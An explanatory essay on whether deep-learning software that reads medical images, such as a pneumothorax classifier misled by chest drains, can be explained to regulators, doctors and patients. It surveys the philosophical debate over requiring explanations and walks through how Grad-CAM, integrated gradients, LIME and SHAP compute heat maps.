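# Can Deep Learning for Medical Imaging Be Explained to Regulators and the Public?

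## How a network reads a scan, and what explaining it could mean

Much of the software that now reads medical images uses deep learning. Its programs, called deep neural networks, consist of many layers of numerical operations whose settings come from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and colleagues, 2026) describes radiologists using these networks to read mammograms, find lung nodules and flag bleeding in the brain, and on some tasks the networks match or beat expert physicians. But a person can inspect both the image and the result and still be unable to follow how the network got from one to the other. Engineers call such a program an opaque model, or a black box.

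The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may be sold in the US, keeps a public list of authorised devices that use AI. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries, 1,230 of them (76%) in radiology. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), that count reflects the FDA's update of 4 September 2026, which includes decisions up to 29 June. IntuitionLabs also quotes the FDA's warning that the list is not comprehensive.

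The figure has other caveats. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, point out that each entry is an authorisation, so an updated version of an old product can appear as a second entry. "Radiology" refers to the FDA panel responsible for the device, and it includes software for planning radiation therapy as well as for detecting disease. Radiology's share also fell from 85.5% of authorisations in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025. Even so, most medical AI the FDA has authorised works with images.

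### From pixels to a score

Suppose a man is in hospital with a pneumothorax, which is air in the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors have put a chest drain, a thin plastic tube, into his left side to let the air out. The next day they take another chest X-ray to check whether any air remains, and the hospital's software runs the image through a classifier, a network that sorts images into categories. The classifier returns a score of 0.87 for pneumothorax.

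A digital X-ray is a grid of numbers, one brightness value for each pixel. The software first shrinks the grid to a fixed size, say 320 by 320, and rescales the values to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). That leaves 102,400 numbers. Shrinking the image loses some information. For example, it can blur the very fine white line that marks the edge of a partly collapsed lung.

The first layer then passes filters over the grid. A filter is a small square of numbers called weights. Suppose a filter has three rows and three columns, with −1 throughout the left column, 0 throughout the middle and +1 throughout the right. At each position, the software multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the nine results. The sum is 0 over an even patch of grey, because the positives and negatives cancel. The sum is 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 2.4 over a boundary where the left-hand pixels are dark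 (0.1) and the right-hand ones are bright (0.9). Sliding the filter across the image produces a new grid, with large numbers wherever the image changes from dark to bright from left to right.

A layer has dozens of these filters or more, and each produces its own grid. The software sets the negative values to zero, because without some step of this kind the whole stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum. It then passes the grids to the next layer, whose filters combine them. Combinations of edges can pick out lines and curves, and combinations of those can pick out larger shapes, such as a rib, a tube or the border of a lung.

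At the end, the network has reduced the image to a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, each measuring how strongly a pattern from its late layers appeared. It multiplies each number by a final weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a total, $z$. The formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any total to a value between 0 and 1. For this X-ray, $z$ is 1.90, which gives 0.87.

Those weights start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them without an engineer choosing their values. The developer collects many thousands of X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax", with the labels often taken from radiologists' old reports. For each image the software computes a score $p$ and then a penalty, which is $-\ln p$ if the label is "pneumothorax" and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is not. A score of 0.87 gives a penalty of 0.14 when the label is positive and 2.04 when it is negative. The software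 uses calculus to find which way to nudge each weight to shrink the penalty a little. It nudges them all, then repeats the process with more images until the penalties stop falling.

During training, a network can learn any pattern that lowers the penalty, whether or not it involves the lungs. In many hospital archives, X-rays that show a pneumothorax often also show a chest drain, because the drain is the treatment. A network that responds to drains will therefore score well in training, and Durak and colleagues report that pneumothorax models have learned to do this. The drain is then a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on the question. This shortcut is particularly bad for the man in this example, because his doctors only want to know whether any air remains, and he has a drain either way.

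Requiring the developer to publish all of the network's parameters (its adjustable weights and constants) would not show whether the 0.87 came from the edge of his lung or from the tube in his side. DenseNet-121, a design that many chest X-ray studies have used, has about seven million parameters. A reader could work through several billion multiplications, arrive at 0.87, and still not know whether the tube was responsible.

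The length of the printed parameter list is only part of the problem, because a single parameter has no meaning by itself. Reordering the filters in one layer, with the matching change in the next, changes the list but not any patient's score. The reader lacks a mechanistic account, meaning a description of the internal steps that cause the output, detailed enough to predict what changing them would do.

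### What counts as an explanation

An explanation here means information that lets a particular person understand why a model produced an output or how it behaves in general. "When the software paints out the drain, the score falls from 0.87 to 0.35" would be an explanation of this result. The 14,000 pages would not be, because no one can learn anything from them.

Transparency, by contrast, means disclosing facts about a system, such as its training data, tested performance and limits, whether or not anyone understands how it works. The developer might disclose that the classifier misses more cases in patients who have no drain. That is valuable to know, but it doesn't explain where the 0.87 came from. A company could also explain one result well while disclosing nothing about its testing.

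Writers use "interpretability" loosely, often as a synonym for explainability. More narrowly, it means how well a person can follow the steps a model itself uses. An interpretable-by-design model for this X-ray might trace the edge of the lung, measure the gap between it and the chest wall in millimetres, and report a pneumothorax when the gap exceeds a stated limit. A doctor could check the measurement with a ruler. The classifier in the example has no steps that a person can follow in this way, so any explanation of its score has to be post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces it after training. In radiology this is most often a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that the method scores as important.

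Suppose the heat map for this man highlights the top of his left lung, where air tends to collect when a patient is upright. A radiologist would find this explanation plausible, meaning that it looks reasonable to a person. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model actually computed. If the score came from the drain, this heat map is plausible but unfaithful. A heat map that highlighted the drain instead would look wrong, but it would be faithful and far more useful because it would expose the fault. Durak and colleagues consider the plausible but unfaithful case the more worrying of the two, because nobody can tell it from a good explanation by looking. Checking faithfulness requires testing the model, for example by painting out the drain and running the image again.

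The explanations so far are local, because they concern one score for one man. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across all cases, for instance "drains push the score up, whether or not air is present". Neither can replace the other. Even if the global statement is true, the lung edge could have contributed most to this man's score. A single heat map could not establish the global statement, though a developer who pooled hundreds of them might begin to suspect it.

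### Four people, one X-ray

The developer wants to know what to fix. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) ("XAI" is short for explainable AI) works through a hospital example and puts high performance and reliability first among developers' requirements. The global finding about drains helps the developer, and more technical detail makes it more helpful, because it suggests collecting X-rays that show drains without air and air without drains, then retraining the network.

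A regulator has to decide whether the product is safe for everyone it will be used on, so they need to know when it fails. It might miss more cases in patients without drains, on portable machines, or on another manufacturer's scanner. Comparing error rates across these groups would show this, but this man's 0.87 comes from only one case among thousands. There is some direct evidence that regulators see it this way. In the workshops and pilot study behind *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), regulators showed no strong interest in how a model decides a specific case and cared mainly about whether clinicians could use the explanations safely and effectively. This was one project, and regulators elsewhere may differ.

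The doctor on the ward has to deal with this one case, and a score of 0.87 is less help than it looks. It can be read as an 87% chance that air remains, but only if someone has checked, on patients like this one, that about 87 in 100 images with such a score show a pneumothorax. Durak and colleagues explain that the score indicates how strongly the model favours a prediction, not how reliable that prediction is.

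False alarms add to the difficulty. *Generalizable and Explainable Deep Learning for Medical Image Computing* (2025) notes that even a good model typically produces many more false positives than true ones. This can happen when a condition is rare. Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 chest X-rays through a classifier, 10 of them show a pneumothorax, and the classifier is right 90% of the time on both the sick and the healthy. It flags 9 of the 10, but also 99 of the 990 others, so only 9 of its 108 alarms are real. A doctor facing one alarm wants to know whether it is real, and can't tell that from an overall error rate.

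Clinicians in the *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* project valued local explanations and said these raised their trust, particularly when the explanation agreed with their clinical knowledge. This is a concern because such agreement makes an explanation plausible but doesn't show that it reflects how the model works. Clinicians would trust a model that detects drains instead of disease just as much if its heat map looked right to them. Some of the clinicians also found the visual explanations confusing and slow to use in a busy setting. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) contrasts a senior cardiologist with an overburdened resident, who may differ in how much time they have for an explanation and how much they trust automation to begin with.

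The same work warns that designing explanations around the clinician can leave out the patient, whom the decision affects most. This patient wants to know what the result means for his care, such as whether the drain stays in, whether a doctor has also looked at the image, and what happens if the software is wrong. "The software flagged some remaining air, the radiologist checked and agrees, and we will leave the drain in until tomorrow" may be a complete answer for him, although it contains nothing about the network. Another patient might want to know much more.

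An answer that suits one of these people can be useless to another. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that regulators and auditors tend to need formality and accountability, which may conflict with end-users' desire for simplicity and developers' desire for efficiency. In interviews discussed in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), Hoffman and colleagues found that people take up the viewpoints of different roles at different times. A radiologist who needs a local explanation while reading scans in the morning may need error rates by scanner type for a hospital purchasing committee meeting that afternoon.

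### From single findings to whole reports

The classifier in the example detects one condition, as many early systems did, but newer products cover more. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a DeepHealth tool that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, as Imaging Technology News reported in *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The tool runs on a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Other foundation models draft radiology reports, though Mesko found no device on the FDA's list in September that used generative AI, which composes text or images.

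A drafted report requires much more explanation than a single score, because any sentence in it ("small left pneumothorax, drain in place") could be right for the wrong reason. The model can also write out reasons for its findings, but Durak and colleagues caution that such reasons give an appearance of transparency and may not describe the computation at all. The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations therefore applies to written reasons as much as to heat maps.

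In the example, the full list of parameters is perfectly faithful to the model but helps nobody, while a heat map that highlights the lung when the drain produced the score is false, even though it may completely satisfy the doctor. Evidence about any method between these extremes therefore has to show both whether the explanation is true of the model and whether it helps the person who receives it.

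## Arguments over whether medical AI must be explained

A regulator could bar hospitals from using the pneumothorax classifier until its maker supplied an explanation with every score. Philosophers, lawyers and doctors disagree about whether that would be a good rule. Hardly any of them think a full mechanistic account of such a network is available. They argue over whether good test results can substitute for one, and whether the partial explanations developers can supply are worth having.

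### Aspirin, lithium and tested reliability

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made an influential case against requiring medical AI to be explained. London first considers why people expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will bear a load, and the explanation deserves trust because engineers know nearly all the causes at work. London argues that medicine is different. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of prescribing lithium to stabilize patients' moods, they were still unsure why it helped. They had good reason to use both drugs anyway, because patients improved.

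London adds that medical explanations have often been wrong. Surgeons treating breast cancer long removed as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene in the hope that it would protect them, and more of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group. London concludes that careful testing should matter more than explanation. Choosing a less accurate model because people can follow it means missed diagnoses, and London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

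Each step of this argument has been challenged or should be. In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) grant that doctors often rely on experience alone, but argue that they should still give an explanation where one is possible. Lithium's effects stayed unexplained because nobody knew how to find out more. A classifier is much easier to investigate, since its developer can rerun it on one X-ray a thousand times, covering a different part each time, without harming anyone.

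The breast cancer example is also weaker evidence than it seems. The surgeons' theory was a false claim about a disease, and the poor record of such claims is little guide to the reliability of claims about software, such as "the drain produced this score." The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that readable models have to be less accurate.

London's own hardest case is a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It ranked patients with asthma as lower risk because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight on asthma and correct it. London replies that the network was right about who dies under usual care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs care most. That is true, but the network would have passed an accuracy test on more records from the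 same hospitals. Somebody had to notice that asthma lowered the score before anyone could object to using the network for that decision.

### Where drugs and software differ

In a 2021 article in *Science*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues also compare medical AI to drugs. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe. They trust it because the FDA approved it and other experts keep scrutinizing it. Babic and colleagues think medical AI could earn trust in the same way.

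The comparison with drugs is weakest on whether test results apply elsewhere. Every tablet of a drug contains the same compound, so a trial in one city is informative about patients in another, even though their bodies vary. A classifier's input, however, depends on the scanner, its settings and how the technician positioned the patient. Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, point out that even a "locked" model, whose parameters no longer change, has a fixed performance only for patients like those it learned from. Amann and colleagues cite a model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that had learned to recognise the X-ray machine used for the sickest patients, and whose performance fell sharply elsewhere.

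Manufacturers also revise software, often while keeping its name. A drug company that altered its molecule would have a new drug to test.

Drugs and classifiers may also differ in the quality of their evidence. In a randomised drug trial, chance determines who receives the drug, so a large difference in outcomes is probably due to the drug. Developers can evaluate a classifier far more cheaply by running it on stored images and comparing its outputs with the labels, but this doesn't show whether patients do better when their doctors use the software. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the US market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, under which developers must show substantial equivalence to a device already on sale but usually don't need a clinical trial. Defending an opaque classifier by comparing it to aspirin may therefore assume evidence that the classifier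 lacks. London and Babic's group both recognise this problem and call for more trials, but their case against requiring explanations is much weaker for a product that has never been tested in a trial.

Aspirin's history gives some reason to be cautious about averages. The drug had been on sale for about eighty years when American researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. A drug that helped most people had been harming one group. But the researchers found the link by comparing which children had taken aspirin, without knowing the mechanism. The episode supports monitoring results after approval at least as strongly as it supports demanding explanations.

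### Believing a result because the process is reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the appeal to testing a theoretical basis, which they call computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a system's result if the process that produced it yields trustworthy results most of the time. The doctor doesn't need to follow the process. Several indicators can show that it is reliable:

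- developers have checked its outputs against known solutions and against experimental data;
- its results do not depend on some quirk of how they built the model;
- it has a record of successful use;
- experts in the field have assessed it.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot give doctors a reason to trust an opaque classifier. Suppose a second program, P, produces a heat map that supposedly shows how the classifier, A, reached its score. The doctor now needs a reason to trust P. If P is opaque too, the doctor has the same problem with P as with A, and using a third program to explain P would raise it again.

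This argument overlooks experiments such as painting out the drain. By checking whether the score then falls, the developer gets evidence for or against the heat map, even with no idea how P works. Trust in P can therefore be based on testing, as reliabilism recommends for A.

Another difficulty is deciding which process has to be reliable, which philosophers call the generality problem. Suppose the classifier is right for 95% of patients without a chest drain and 60% of patients with one, and one patient in ten has a drain. Its overall accuracy is 91.5% (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60%). The man in the last section has a drain, so the relevant figure for him is 60%. A reliabilist can say that his doctor should use the lower figure, but only if someone has already worked out that drains make a difference.

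Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies between hospitals, citing Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, in New York and Copenhagen. They also propose transparency, meaning methods that show a model's inner workings, as a further indicator of reliability, and call it necessary but not sufficient. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency. In *Response to our reviewers*, they say the most prominent worry their critics share is about the merits of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

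They are more convincing on the limits of reliability. Suppose a reliable system warns that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the warning and want to keep the baby safe, but the warning doesn't settle whether to treat at once. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between justified belief and justified action. They find some of the original paper's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

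### "Ersatz understanding" and "false hope"

Babic and colleagues argue that even someone who would like explanations might oppose a rule requiring them if the available ones are bad enough. They say explainable AI usually fits a second, simpler model to the outputs of the opaque one. The simpler model cannot match the original perfectly, or there would be no difference between them. Its explanation may therefore differ from the actual reasons for a prediction, yet doctors who read it will feel that they understand, a feeling Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding".

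They also list practical faults. Changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation. An approximate explanation may mislead people investigating a mistake. A rule that allowed only models with good simple approximations could exclude the most accurate ones, and they think this risk is particularly high in image recognition.

The first step describes only some methods. Painting out part of an image and rerunning the classifier involves no second model, and many heat maps are calculated from the network's own weights. The second step treats any imperfection as serious, but a summary that was right about the drain and left out everything else would be very useful to the man's doctor. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue similarly in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They accept that post-hoc explanations may not replicate a model's exact reasoning,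 but argue that they can still improve users' working knowledge of the system, improve the accuracy of doctors who use it and help those doctors justify their decisions. The claim about accuracy needs support from experiments with doctors.

Babic and colleagues' alternative is also close to an explanation. Besides trials for at least some of the riskier devices, they suggest letting people ask what the output would be if the inputs were changed. A doctor who asked this with the drain painted out of the image would learn something about why the score was 0.87.

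They also make an exception for rationing. If software estimates kidney damage to decide who gets a scarce dialysis machine, they would require a model with readable rules from the start, and would accept some loss of accuracy to make the procedure fair.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, focus on decisions about individual patients. A heat map marks an area without showing which feature in it mattered, so a bright patch at the top of a lung could reflect air, a rib or the tip of a chest drain. Ghassemi and colleagues instead recommend rigorous validation, both internal (on data from the same source as the training data) and external (on data from elsewhere). They consider this a more direct way to achieve the safety that people hope to get from explanations.

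Validation is also limited, because it covers only the hospitals and patients that somebody chose to test. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report of a talk by Ghassemi, describes a use for explanations here. Ghassemi warned that advice that seems transparent can make doctors overconfident, but recommended using explanations in audits to catch a system's flaws and biases. Babic and colleagues also accept that researchers may use explanations to form hypotheses and improve a system. So the leading opponents of a requirement object to making explanations a condition of sale or use, but still want developers and auditors to have these tools.

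### Consent, responsibility and finding errors

Amann and colleagues conclude that leaving out explainability threatens core values of medicine. They argue, for example, that a patient's informed consent is defective when a doctor uses an opaque system, because the patient must understand the procedure's core principles and risks and the doctor cannot supply that information.

Critics reject the first premise. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review, quotes the reply that consent has only ever required knowledge of risks and benefits, not mechanism. The second premise is also doubtful, given how little Amann and colleagues ask for. At a minimum, they want doctors to be able to describe the system's inputs and outputs and how it learned from examples. A doctor could describe all of that for a completely opaque classifier,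 which would provide transparency but would not explain any particular score.

The same review includes a better argument, based on dignity. A patient who hears how the doctor reached an upsetting diagnosis gains at least some sense of why they received it. Gerdes (2025) warns that replacing explanation with accuracy would create a "double paternalism" in which the doctor follows a recommendation that nobody can explain and the patient follows the doctor.

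On responsibility, Amann and colleagues fear that doctors will obey an opaque system to protect themselves from lawsuits. Durán and Jongsma answer that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they cannot fully explain. Amann and colleagues see a difference, because medical experts understand in general how a scan or laboratory test produces its result, even if nobody can explain one particular reading. With AI, some methods can rank the features behind a single prediction even when nobody understands in general how the system produces its results.

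Their strongest argument is that explanations could reveal systematic errors, which arise when the training data do not represent the patients, though they will seldom reveal random ones. If software disagrees with a doctor, an explanation could show that the software relied on something irrelevant, such as the drain. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, also value transparency because it lets doctors engage critically with a recommendation.

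This argument holds only if the explanation is faithful, since a merely plausible one would make the doctor more confident in a mistake. The doctor must also have time, and Amann and colleagues themselves admit that doctors will rarely be able to analyse a disagreement in depth.

Their position is more conditional than their conclusion suggests. They write that performance is sufficient only where an explanation is impossible. Ghassemi and colleagues oppose requiring explanations when suitable methods are lacking. Both could be right in principle. They disagree on the factual question of whether current methods provide explanations good enough to rely on.

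### What a patient needs in order to object

Ploug and Holm argue that patients should be able to contest a diagnosis, and that a right to disagree is worthless without information. In their 2020 paper, they identify four things a patient might challenge and derive from them thirteen pieces of information the patient would need.

| What the patient may contest | What the patient can ask to know |
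|---|---|
| Use of personal data | Types of data; where they came from |
| Bias | The training data; who labelled them; what tests for bias the system had |
| Performance | How accurate the system is; how testers measured this; the key inputs behind this diagnosis; alternatives and their probabilities; what would lead to reconsideration |
| Division of labour | The part AI played; the part people played; who is responsible |

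Few patients will want all of this. The only duty in every case is to tell the patient that a doctor used advice from AI, while the hospital and developer keep the rest ready in case someone asks.

Ploug and Holm say that these requirements do not reduce accuracy, because they demand so little insight into the model. This is plainly true of most of the thirteen, since a developer can name the training data of even the most opaque network. But identifying the "key inputs behind this diagnosis" can require more insight. For a blood test, they might be two or three measurements. For an X-ray, the key input is some part of the image, and identifying it takes a heat map or a similar method, whose faithfulness Babic and Ghassemi question.

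Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, are more pessimistic about such methods. They borrow an example from the philosopher John Passmore: if an adult asks why Jones died, "all men are mortal" is true but explains nothing, because the adult already knew it and wanted to know something else. Patients who question a diagnosis may want to know how certain it is, why it differs from what they expected, or whether something improper influenced it. A list of the features a model uses will often not answer these questions. For example, a patient who suspects commercial influence needs to know who built the system and who profits from it.

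A surprised patient typically asks "why X and not Y?" Ploug and Holm argue that doctors are used to this question because they diagnose by comparing possible explanations of the symptoms, whereas most AI systems work up from the data and never explicitly compare outcomes. This overstates the difference, because a network that gives one condition 77% and another 10%, as in the paper's own example, has in a sense ranked them, and a developer can test which parts of the image favour one over the other. The paper also says that most explanation methods cover a system in general, but a heat map concerns one image. The main point still holds. The man with the drain may say, "I can breathe perfectly well, so why do you think there is still air in there?" A good answer would mention that a small pneumothorax need not cause breathlessness, which is not something an analysis of the classifier would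 show.

### Whether doctors' own reasons are faithful

Opponents of requiring explanations often reply that doctors' reasoning is opaque too. London describes clinical judgement as the work of a neural network in the doctor's head that other people cannot inspect. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, similarly argues in the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* that people and neural networks can both read a handwritten number, but neither can explain how.

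Doctors do at least give reasons, but those may not be what led to their decisions. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, and none of them mentioned its position when explaining the choice. A radiologist who cites the edge of the lung as the reason for a diagnosis may likewise have been swayed by the drain.

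If so, London's side is right that medicine cannot always require faithful reasons, since that would disqualify radiologists too. Stated reasons can still be useful because others can check them. If a radiologist reports "a white line two centimetres from the chest wall", a colleague can look for it on the X-ray, however the radiologist actually reached the diagnosis. A patch of colour over the lung can't be checked in this way because it doesn't state a finding. It would be reasonable to ask software for checkable findings, so long as nobody mistakes them for an account of how the software works.

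Doctors and software also differ in ways that could justify different requirements. A fault in a classifier recurs in every hospital that installs it, so it can affect many more patients than one radiologist's bad habit. Ploug and Holm reject a double standard but agree that the requirements cannot be identical, since it makes no sense to ask for a doctor's training data.

### The opaque surgeon

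In February 2020, Hinton posed a hypothetical choice on Twitter. A patient with cancer can choose an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but cannot explain how it works, or a human surgeon who cures 80%. He asked whether people would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

If the 90% holds for this patient, a ban is very hard to defend, because it would mean 100 fewer cures in every 1,000 operations. Even Amann and colleagues' rule seems to permit the AI surgeon, because Hinton stipulates that an explanation is impossible. But much depends on whether the 90% does hold for this patient. *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* ("A misleading dichotomy and an ethical paradox"), an article in a University of Chile magazine, makes the choice between human and robot depend on how complex the cancer is and how typical the patient is.

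Suppose the trial enrolled patients under 70 with a single tumour, and this patient is 84 and has two. Neither cure rate applies to this patient. The human surgeon can at least say what is unusual about the case and how the operation would change. An explanation of the AI surgeon would help if it showed that the AI's method depended on something that is different in this patient. Otherwise, as London recommends, the system should be tested on such patients before it is used to treat them.

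Now suppose the failures cluster. Of 1,000 patients, 900 belong to a group in which the AI surgeon cures 95%, and 100 to a group in which it cures 45%. That makes 855 + 45 = 900 cures, which is still 90% overall. If the human surgeon cures 80% of both groups, patients in the smaller group should choose the human. Researchers can discover this without knowing how the AI works, but only if they compare the right groups. Age and sex are obvious ones to check. An old surgical implant that interferes with the AI's cameras is easier to miss, and with only ten such patients in the trial, the results might never reveal the problem. An explanation of the AI's decisions could then save lives by suggesting where to look.

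Finally, a patient might ask why they should trust the AI surgeon, and the trial is a good answer. But a cure rate doesn't answer a patient who asks why they should have an operation at all when radiotherapy might save their voice. Durán and Jongsma would have the doctor explain what each treatment would mean for the patient, and when a system offers only one option, they blame the lack of choice rather than opacity. A patient who still objects could use the rights that Holm (2024) lists, which include a second opinion and care from humans only. A right to refuse would protect this patient without taking the AI surgeon away from everyone who prefers its 90% cure rate.

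Medical imaging seldom offers such a clear choice, because a doctor usually reads the scan with the software's help. The human's 80% would then need to be compared with the success rate of doctors who use the software. Babic and colleagues therefore want regulators to ask how well a system performs when its intended users work with it.

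## How heat maps are computed and how they fare in controlled tests

Whether regulators should ask for explanations depends partly on how good the available ones are, and in medical imaging these are usually heat maps. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026) reviewed 371 studies published between 2017 and 2024. Of these, 82% relied on post-hoc methods, most often visualisations. Nearly half of the studies reported no check on their explanations. Of the 193 that reported one, 104 used expert or user opinion and only 10 relied on quantitative measures.

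Asking an expert whether a heat map looks right tests its plausibility, and so does measuring how well the map overlaps a radiologist's outline of the disease. To test faithfulness, a researcher changes the network or the image and checks whether the map fits what the network then does. Researchers sometimes report good overlap as though it showed faithfulness.

### Grad-CAM

The most popular method is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in a 2016 paper of the same name. It uses the feature maps, or grids, that the network's last filters produce. Selvaraju and colleagues chose these maps because late filters respond to large, meaningful patterns, and the maps still record roughly where each pattern appeared.

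Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the number in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, and let $z$ be the network's total for pneumothorax, before the formula that turns it into a score between 0 and 1. The software first calculates the gradient $\partial z/\partial A^k_{ij}$, which is how fast $z$ would rise if that one number increased. It then averages the gradients over all $N$ positions in the map to get a single weight for the map:

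$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Finally, it multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results, and replaces negative numbers with zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Suppose a tiny network has just two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.25. The weighted sum is

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}-0.25\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\4&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&-0.5\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

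and the heat map keeps

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The overlay will be hottest at the top left, cooler at the bottom right and blank elsewhere.

The four numbers before clipping add up to 1.5. If the network gets $z$ by adding them together with a constant of 0.4, then $z$ is 1.90, as it was for the man with the chest drain. In a network this simple, the unclipped grid shows exactly how much each cell contributed to the total. Clipping hides the two cells that counted against pneumothorax, so the doctor sees the +3 of evidence for it but not the −1.5 against it. Selvaraju and colleagues clip because negative cells probably belong to other categories, and because maps without clipping were worse at locating objects. Those reasons concern where the colour should fall, but clipping also makes the map a less complete account of the score.

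Many networks have further layers between the feature maps and $z$. The gradient then varies by position, so a single averaged weight is only an approximation.

Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. A typical network takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and ends with feature maps of 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels when the software stretches the map over the image. If the X-ray shows a region 35 centimetres wide, each cell is 5 centimetres across, so the edge of a collapsed lung and the tip of a drain can easily fit in the same cell. The software smooths the boundaries between cells, which makes the overlay look more precise than it is. Each cell's value also depends on a much larger area than the square beneath it, because every layer of filters combines neighbouring positions.

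Even so, there is some evidence that Grad-CAM is faithful. Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps were very similar to those made by covering each part of an image in turn and recording how far the score falls, and Grad-CAM needed only a small fraction of the computation.

### Integrated gradients and dark pixels

Other methods give a value to every pixel. The simplest uses the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel, but this can miss an important feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its input $x$ rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the method gives $x$ a value of zero, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1.

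Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image $x'$ and moves towards the real image $x$ in small steps. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the total change in the pixel:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Here $F$ is the score and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives a credit of 1, the right answer. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the credits always add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, a property they call completeness. If an all-black image scored 0.05, the credits for the man's X-ray would add up to 0.82.

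They recommend a black baseline for object recognition, because a black image shows no objects. But with this baseline, any black pixel in an X-ray has $x_i-x'_i=0$ and gets zero credit, however strongly the network depends on it. Nearly black pixels also get little credit. With the same average gradient, a pixel of brightness 0.05 gets one eighteenth of the credit of a pixel at 0.90.

A pneumothorax looks dark because air blocks few X-rays. Radiologists look for the thin white line at the lung's edge and a dark region beyond it without the faint shadows of blood vessels. Suppose a network had correctly learned to use that dark region. Integrated gradients with a black baseline would give the region very little credit, and the overlay would highlight bright structures nearby, such as ribs and the drain. A white baseline would do the opposite. Both calculations are correct, but they divide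 the difference between this X-ray's score and that of a black or white image among its pixels, and the doctor probably wasn't asking about either comparison.

Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The pixels the method highlighted seemed to show lesions, with positive values around the edges and negative values inside.

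### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP can work from the network's scores alone, without access to its internal workings. For example, the developer might make four versions of the man's X-ray.

| Visible in the image | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither lung edge nor drain | 0.10 |
| Lung edge only | 0.35 |
| Drain only | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.87 |

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) divides the image into patches, hides random combinations of them and records the model's score for each version. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these scores, counting the versions closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum become the heat map.

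SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each raises the score. The lung edge raises the score by 0.25 if it comes first and by 0.17 if it comes after the drain, so its credit is the average, 0.21. The drain's credit is the average of 0.60 and 0.52, or 0.56. The two credits add up to the whole rise in the score, from 0.10 to 0.87.

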